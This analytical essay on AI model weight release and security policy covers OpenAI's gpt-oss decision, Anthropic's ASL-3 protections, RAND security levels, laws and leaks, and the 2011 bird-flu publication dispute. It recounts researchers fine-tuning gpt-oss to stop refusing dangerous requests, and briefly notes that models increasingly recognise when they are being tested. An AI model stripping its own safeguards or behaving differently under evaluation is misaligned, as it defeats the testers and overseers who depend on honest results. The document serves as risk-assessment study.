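Large models would probably give China less leverage than rare earths do, because many foreign users could switch to American services. Officials could hold back new open models by no longer granting automatic licences, but this would also hurt Chinese developers, who have won foreign users largely by publishing their weights. The draft's generous treatment of APIs and open releases fits the aim of protecting intellectual property better than that of gaining leverage, though a licensing system would make it easier for officials to use new models in negotiations later.

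## OpenAI's gpt-oss: how a developer decides to publish weights

American developers do not need a licence to publish weights, so each company decides for itself. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared it with models people could already use.

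### Two earlier releases

OpenAI had delayed publishing a model's weights before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and warned that people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. At first it published only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published a replica of the full model.

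This approach, called staged release, gives a developer time to see how people use a weaker model before publishing a stronger one. A developer that regrets a release can cancel the next one, but it cannot take back weights it has already published.

In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. Within about a week, someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files spread over BitTorrent, where users copy pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central site to shut down. That July, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence.

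### The decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in March 2025 that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In July, OpenAI postponed the release indefinitely over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The company published the models a few weeks later.

The larger model has about 117 billion weights but runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in this kind of work, so training probably took fewer than 8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold in the January 2025 export rule, so the rule would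 not have covered gpt-oss even if OpenAI had kept the weights secret.

OpenAI had several reasons to publish the weights. Its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions organisations that want to keep data on their own computers and users in poorer countries who cannot afford closed models. The company also wanted developers around the world to build on American models, at a time when its strongest open competitors were Chinese.

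### Training the model to do its worst

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested safety by sending the model dangerous requests and counting how many it refused. This measures the safety of the model only as released, but an attacker can retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore retrained the model as they thought a capable attacker would and tested the result.

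The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, after which it rarely refused them and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, including practice at searching the web, and separately trained a version on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not publish either version.

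The researchers judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI systems that improve themselves, but the researchers left that category out because gpt-oss was not close to High in it and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

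The retraining greatly raised scores on some biology tests. On one set of questions about the stages of making and using a biological weapon, the ordinary gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the researchers' estimate of 20 per cent for human experts. But on one test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, none of the models matched the median expert's score of 42 per cent.

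The researchers mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. The retrained gpt-oss beat it by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

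The hacking training achieved little. After practising on 264 competition puzzles, the model improved slightly on professional-level ones, but the change was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

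OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and the company published the ordinary version.

### How far to trust the result

The conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Since gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, the safety margin in biology may have been thin.

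The attack could also have been stronger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that they gave the model fairly simple tools. They did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. People who downloaded gpt-oss can keep it for years and use any better methods researchers develop, so a pre-release test can only estimate the worst case at that date.

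Such tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

Outside reviewers had some influence on the test, though OpenAI made the decision to publish. The company showed an early draft to SecureBio, to METR, which evaluates AI models, and to the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. For example, it added a new test of laboratory problem-solving.

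### Marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether publishing gpt-oss would add much to the dangerous biological abilities already available in open models. This is a question about marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates compared with what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers had argued in 2024 that debates about open models should use this standard. For similar reasons, the American export rule excluded closed models less capable than the best open one.

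OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk of releasing the weights was small. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

OpenAI's decision to publish the weights depended partly on its competitors' models. At first it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. Two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during testing, and OpenAI cited their performance as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. These releases strengthened the case for publishing, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

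Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do. That would make gpt-oss's contribution look larger than it was. But the test scores also leave out ease of use, which the researchers list among the factors they did not measure. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it needs at least nine 80-gigabyte chips. An attacker who can afford only one such chip can run gpt-oss but not R1, and so gains more from gpt-oss than the difference in scores suggests.

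A more serious objection is that many small additions can add up to a large one. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and a model that scores 60 could help a novice make a weapon. Five developers in turn publish models, each four points better than the last. The fifth model scores 60, though each developer can truthfully claim that its own release added little.

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and propose that developers also consider absolute risk, refusing to publish a model that is too dangerous even if it is only slightly better than existing ones. With a limit of 55 in the example, the fourth developer would have to stop. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss, since the retrained model had to stay below High regardless of what competitors had released.

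An absolute limit is harder to defend once another company has published a model above it, because refusing to publish a similar model then gives up the benefits and may prevent little harm. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to several conditions, including a public acknowledgement. This exception is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer has one, the least cautious developer can loosen the limit for all of them. Marginal risk is therefore a poor guide to when a series of releases should stop, even though it is a good measure of how much one release matters.

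### What a developer can attach to the weights

OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the material. It added a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. These terms give OpenAI little control, but stricter ones might not have given it much more. Meta banned military use of its models, but they were allegedly put to Chinese military use anyway.

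Licence terms have more effect on companies with lawyers and money to lose than on individuals. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold rights to the models from people living in the European Union and companies based there, though they may use products that others build with the models. A large German manufacturer would probably comply, since it could be sued and its customers might ask about its software. A student in Lyon can download a copy that someone else has posted, and Meta is unlikely to find out.

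A developer can also require people to identify themselves and approve each person before they can download the weights, as Meta did with LLaMA. A leak becomes more likely as more people are approved. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 20 recipients it is about 2 per cent. Individual approval can therefore work for a few auditors, but it is unlikely to keep a popular model contained for long. It may still discourage casual misuse and give the developer a list of suspects after a leak.

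In March 2023, Meta got GitHub to take down a program that downloaded the LLaMA weights, but people who already had the files kept them.

Companies that host open models can enforce rules on their own customers, as any API provider can, but not on people who run the model on their own computers. OpenAI arranged for Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies to host gpt-oss. It warns that businesses using the model may have to add their own safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's products.

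### Safeguards meant to survive release

Because people can train away a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous material in the first place. OpenAI filtered hazardous text, especially about biological weapons, out of the training data for gpt-oss. It also roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets.

Halving the biology data seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. They trained both models not to refuse, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This is only weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. But it suggests attackers would not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology.

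More thorough filtering has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, and the filtering did not noticeably reduce their other abilities.

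But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. An attacker could connect such a model to a search engine, much as OpenAI's researchers had gpt-oss browse the web. The models were also small, and a larger one might infer more of the missing knowledge. Filtering looks most useful against people who cannot find or recognise the right documents, and less useful against experts who already have them.

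Other methods try to make the finished weights hard to alter. Özcan and colleagues describe three: training a model to resist later tampering, encrypting some of its weights so that only people with a key can modify it, and "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge. They consider all three methods to be at an early stage. A 2024 study by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined several defences against tampering and found that tests could easily make them look more durable than they were. A defence that resists the attack its inventors tried may fail against a slightly different one.

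Wallace and colleagues think that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the High level, and developers would then need new safeguards to keep publishing weights safely.

### Other developers' criteria

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a policy on severe risks. The policies differ, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has followed its own.

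Under its 2025 policy, Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack unless it could first reduce the risk. Meta released Llama 4 that April but published no assessment of the models against this policy, which did not require it to do so. Özcan and colleagues also found that the French developer Mistral had published rules for screening users' inputs but no tests for dangerous abilities. They contrast Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed and had warned of possible weapons risks from Claude Opus 4, with DeepSeek, which published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general benchmark. That benchmark does not measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been more dangerous, but no common test existed that could settle the question.

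Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In 2026 Meta published the weights of its Muse Glimmer model but not those of Muse Spark. Safety is one possible reason for the split, but a company can also publish one model to attract outside programmers and keep another closed so that it can charge for access.

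OpenAI has continued to publish open-weight models for narrower purposes. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks whether text breaks a policy that the user supplies (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Its two versions are fine-tuned copies of the gpt-oss models, so they probably add little for an attacker who already has the originals. OpenAI also released the weights of Privacy Filter, which finds and masks personal details in documents. It has only 1.5 billion weights and can run on the user's own machine, so users don't have to send unmasked documents elsewhere. OpenAI described none of the releases it listed on its research page between 9 July and 4 November 2026 as open-weight, including GPT-6 Astra.

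### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing these separate decisions with a shared system of tiers. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to set risk thresholds and testing methods. Developers could keep publishing most models openly, but if a model exceeded a threshold and had clear scientific value, they would give its weights only to vetted researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patients' records. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without them.

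The proposal would make it harder for a company to pick a test that suited its plans. It would also address the problem of small additions, because the thresholds would stay the same when a competitor published a slightly better model. But the institutes have different priorities, and most have no power to stop a developer from ignoring the thresholds and releasing its weights publicly.

Vetted downloads would also have the weakness that LLaMA exposed, because one careless or dishonest researcher could release the file. Özcan and colleagues therefore suggest another option, which is to let researchers experiment on a model inside a controlled computer system without receiving the weights. This protects the file better, but somebody has to pay for the system and decide who may use it. Researchers would also lose some of the freedom that makes open weights useful to them, such as being able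 to alter the model without asking or keep a copy to check their results years later.

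## Claude Opus 4: protecting weights that are not published

Keeping a model's weights unpublished limits who has them only if nobody steals or leaks them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it protected the weights under a stricter security standard than it had applied to any earlier model. It still follows that standard, but in 2026 it withdrew a promise to pause building more dangerous models until it had added stronger protections.

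### What the standard was meant to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could give such help. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, so Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

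Part of the standard dealt with misuse by customers. Another part dealt with security against theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model on other computers without Anthropic's monitoring or safeguards. The security part aimed to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

It covered attackers including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or the roughly ten other groups with state-level resources and the skill to exploit previously unknown software flaws.

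On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also changed the policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard had to cover. According to Anthropic's published history of the policy, the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The term "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover theft by an engineer who worked on the model, though it still covered theft by staff without such access, such as an office manager.

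Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through bypassed safeguards than through stolen weights. It also thought that few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee who posted them online could give many people an unguarded model, as the LLaMA leak had shown.

### The measures Anthropic disclosed

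Anthropic said it had added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission is temporary. A hacker who takes over one employee's account therefore can't get the weights with that account alone, though two colleagues working together might.

The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a precaution included in the January 2025 export rule. Copying two terabytes takes under six hours at 100 megabytes a second but 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team more time to notice. Anthropic called these limits preliminary in 2025 and has not published the speeds it allows. The limits do not stop someone from carrying out a storage device.

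Other controls block unapproved software on staff computers and keep weights out of unauthorised storage. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic added that staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and that its systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even with the correct password. Cloud companies that host the models must use equivalent protections.

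About 5.2 per cent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks in May 2025, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent range expected under the standard.

### RAND's five levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues provided a scale for comparing such protections in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Each security level (SL) on the scale describes the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

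| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
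| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer has to defend against many kinds of attack at once. The RAND report lists 38, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attacks range from bribing staff to tampering with hardware before delivery.

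ASL-3 resembles SL3 but is weaker in one respect, because SL3 covers attacks by insiders and Anthropic excluded insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic does not claim to reach SL4. In its February 2026 risk report, it acknowledged that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take more investment than it had yet made.

The higher security levels cost money and restrict how people work. To reach SL5, a developer would need to keep the weights on networks cut off from the internet, tightly limit the few remaining connections and check its equipment for tampering. Nevo and colleagues thought this was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach that level.

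Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, began turning the highest level into a standard for data centres. They assumed the same attacker as RAND but argued that the standard should be easy to update and take researchers' productivity into account. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale beyond weights, with five similar levels for protecting training methods and other research ideas. Such ideas are harder to contain than weights because an employee can reveal one in a short conversation.

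Google DeepMind also uses the scale. Its February 2025 framework recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could significantly help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties, and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers. These are targets for future models, and outsiders cannot tell from them what level the company has reached.

Outsiders have publicly verified little of this. Anthropic holds several security certifications and hires specialists to attack its systems. Auditors can confirm that a company follows a sound process, but this doesn't prove that the process would stop a well-funded criminal group. An outside audit of the first ASL-3 design produced suggestions that Anthropic called important but did not describe. Publishing the details could help thieves, but an independent body could review them confidentially and publish only its verdict, which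 would avoid most of that problem.

### The 2026 rewrite

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required protections in place.

The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But security roughly equal to SL4 is now only an industry recommendation, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate the work of large research teams.

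Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, cites competition as the reason. If a careful company paused while less careful ones continued, it would fall behind and the world might be less safe. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases. For example, if it had a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

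The policy now requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company was left with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, since it would judge its own arguments for safety. This objection is largely fair, although outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps its specific promise to maintain ASL-3.

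Under the rewrite, a third party will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review, but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026).

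### Legal duties to protect weights

The European Union's AI Act imposes a security duty on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU, wherever the companies are based. These are models at or near the leading edge in capability that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American export threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models.

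Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act doesn't define "adequate", though its preamble mentions theft and accidental leaks. Companies must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a theft that has not yet caused such harm may not qualify.

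The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific and gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. An earlier draft made SL3 the minimum, but the final text lets each company choose the level, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's exclusion of insiders with access would be acceptable. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

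The Act does not exempt published models from the cybersecurity duty, but the Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them. The Code also does not require signatories to protect a closed model that is less capable than one anyone can download. BIS made a similar exemption in its export rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no minimum level of security, but it requires these developers to follow their own frameworks. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic published a separate Frontier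 Compliance Framework in December 2025 that covers weight protection, so its statements there have legal force, unlike those in its roadmap.

All developers of such models, including smaller ones, must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Stolen weights count as a critical incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model and no one was killed or injured as a result, the company would not have to report the theft under this provision. The duty to describe security does not cover published weights, since they are no longer "unreleased".

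New York's legislature was stricter about theft when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version treated the theft or accidental release of weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds, and requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The amended definition of such an incident largely follows California's, so developers apparently won't have to report a theft that injures nobody in New York either. As in California, the security provision doesn't cover published weights.

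Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to lawmakers, proposes a broader rule under which any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would be a critical safety incident, whether or not it had caused harm. This is a better trigger for reporting because officials could warn other developers before anyone used the stolen model.

### Known thefts and leaks

As of December 2026, no developer is known to have confirmed the theft or leak of a leading model's unpublished weights in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because American developers have little obligation to disclose a theft that causes no harm, reports to the EU's AI Office need not become public, and a skilled thief might go unnoticed.

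The clearest confirmed leak since LLaMA happened in January 2024, when an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed where the copy had come from. Two-person approval inside a developer does not protect weights once a customer has its own copy.

Several later incidents involved stolen or exposed credentials. In early 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using API keys stolen from customers to access OpenAI models on its cloud service and make prohibited images. That May, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had exposed a key on GitHub that gave access to unreleased and privately fine-tuned models. These keys let people use a model through the API but not download its weights, and the company can cancel them. According to a report mentioned during the dispute over the June 2026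 order, a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report did not establish that anyone had taken the weights.

In January 2026, an American jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the systems that connect them. Although the case did not involve weights, Ding had authorised access to Google's network, so it supports taking the threat from insiders seriously.

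### Security and the speed of research

If someone steals the weights, export licences, customer checks and filters on dangerous answers no longer restrict what the thief can do. But a state that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so ordinary criminals would still face the developer's safeguards. Secret theft by a state mainly defeats restrictions aimed at states, while public release by the thief would defeat nearly all of them. The thief also needs expensive chips to run a large model, and the stolen copy falls behind as developers build better ones.

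The argument against stronger security is that researchers constantly copy, alter and test models, and every approval or closed connection slows them down. Anthropic has looked into the most demanding version of this problem, which is working on isolated networks. In *Previous goals* (2026), it reported in May that it doubted such networks would be feasible within one to two years. It also postponed part of the project so staff could work on more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to reduce risk more in the meantime. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to use isolation soon for systems that run finished models. It has not published a figure for the loss.

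Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and isolation would slow its research by 10 per cent. Over a year, the developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress. If isolation also cut the annual chance of a theft that wiped out its lead from 30 to 10 per cent, the developer would save an expected 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. A developer that cared only about its lead would have no reason to prefer either option. It would tend to spend too little on security, because it would ignore the harm that other people would suffer if someone used the stolen model in an attack.

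Competition makes this worse, because a company that accepts the delay may lose customers to one that does not. A legal minimum for every leading developer would reduce that disadvantage, though it would not slow developers in countries without the rule. SL3 is a reasonable minimum for today's most capable closed models, since criminal groups and insiders are realistic threats and many of the defences are already common in other industries. The case for requiring SL5 is weaker until someone has shown that a large research team can work under it. Isolating only the systems that run finished models would be a sensible start, because researchers need to alter those copies less often.

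## Bird flu papers and AI-designed toxins: withholding biological results

Securing a model's weights does not stop people from publishing dangerous results obtained with the model. Biologists faced a similar problem before AI was of much use to them. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on bird flu. Nobody had a way to pass those details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, and the journals eventually published both papers in full. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported a weakness in the screening of DNA orders and arranged for a non-profit organisation to decide who could see the sensitive data.

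### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a form of the virus that could travel through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in humans. The results suggested that H5N1 could evolve in nature to cause a human pandemic. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

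The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, whether the journals should publish them. The board had agreed in 2005 to the publication of research on the 1918 pandemic flu virus, but in December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals print the two studies' conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

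The board had no power to enforce its recommendation. American law has no rule for biology like the "born secret" rule for atomic weapons data. But the NIH agreed with the board, and both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

In February 2012 a meeting convened by the World Health Organization recommended full publication. The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to six to support publishing Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications.

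The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings could help health officials monitor the virus in animals, and that foreign governments might cooperate less if the United States withheld them. The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently and thought his paper could directly enable misuse. They doubted the public would benefit soon, since existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous new strain before it spread.

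*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why redaction failed

Under the December plan, the journals would have printed shortened papers while scientists and officials with a legitimate need received the full versions. But nobody had decided who would choose the recipients. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that one laboratory was in the Netherlands, one journal was international, and no authority was both able and willing to control distribution.

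Export law was another obstacle. Details withheld from the papers would have lost the American exemption for published information, so sharing them with foreigners could have required a licence. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, an analysis of a later dispute over horsepox research, points out that this would have kept the H5N1 details from foreign health officials working with the World Health Organization. Some countries where the virus was circulating in poultry would therefore have had trouble getting information about it.

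The board reversed its advice partly because of these problems and partly because the papers had changed and the majority now considered them less dangerous. Without a way to share the details selectively, the practical choice was to tell everyone or almost no one. Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share such findings. The majority expected scientists to soon produce results too dangerous to publish widely.

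### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also wanted a say in whether Fouchier published, and saw an export licence as its only tool, according to slides hosted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. European Union rules require a licence to send certain technology outside the EU, including information needed to produce some dangerous viruses, so emailing a manuscript to an American journal could count as an export. On 7 March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

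Fouchier at first said he would publish without a licence, which carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. Erasmus then went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed it.

*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes the two exemptions Fouchier relied on. One covers information already in the public domain, and his lawyer argued that other scientists had described the methods before. The other covers basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to understand fundamental principles rather than to achieve a practical goal.

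In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the study went beyond known methods, and took *Science*'s willingness to publish it as further evidence that it was new. The court saw making an airborne virus as a practical goal. It added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, because that would weaken the Netherlands' duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

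An appeals court in Amsterdam set this ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful. Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, so the judges saw no remaining dispute and held that the lower court should not have ruled on the question. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, said in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that a scientist could bring a new case by challenging a refusal or by going to court before applying.

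The government kept its policy, telling parliament in October 2015 that the ruling left export control intact and that researchers had to check before publication whether they needed a licence (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2015).

American export rules are more lenient toward authors because they exempt manuscripts sent to journal editors for publication. The Dutch court instead asked whether the information was already public. On that reading, an exemption for public information does not help someone publishing it for the first time. China's draft rules on model weights have the same gap.

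The Dutch requirement was also easy to avoid in principle. Van der Bruggen thought publishing in a Dutch journal would not formally need an export licence, even though readers worldwide might have the article within minutes. Fouchier had already announced his main results at a conference in Malta, which is in the EU.

### Judging the risk of publication

Enemark objects that the Dutch government could only allow full publication or forbid it. He proposes a licence for "targeted export", under which scientists could send sensitive findings to selected recipients. This would have suited the American board's original plan, though officials would still have had to choose the recipients. Authors would also get less professional credit than from a published paper.

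It was hard to say how much danger redacting the paper would have prevented. Fouchier argued that other scientists had already published ways to make similar viruses. Enemark replies that a paper can still help someone by collecting scattered information and explaining it clearly. But written instructions are often not enough in biology. He cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley showing that weapons work also depends on management and organisation, which are hard to transfer.

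Accidents were a separate concern, because publication might encourage less careful laboratories to repeat the work. Enemark reports that the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated a nearly 20 per cent chance of a researcher somewhere becoming infected over ten years. Redacting the papers might have reduced that risk by limiting how many laboratories could repeat the experiments.

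Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm, but this is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because such attacks are very rare anyway. The case for publishing was reasonable given what the majority believed about the viruses. It was much weaker if the six dissenters were right about Fouchier's data, because the public health benefits depended on surveillance that did not yet work well.

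### The toxic molecules of 2022

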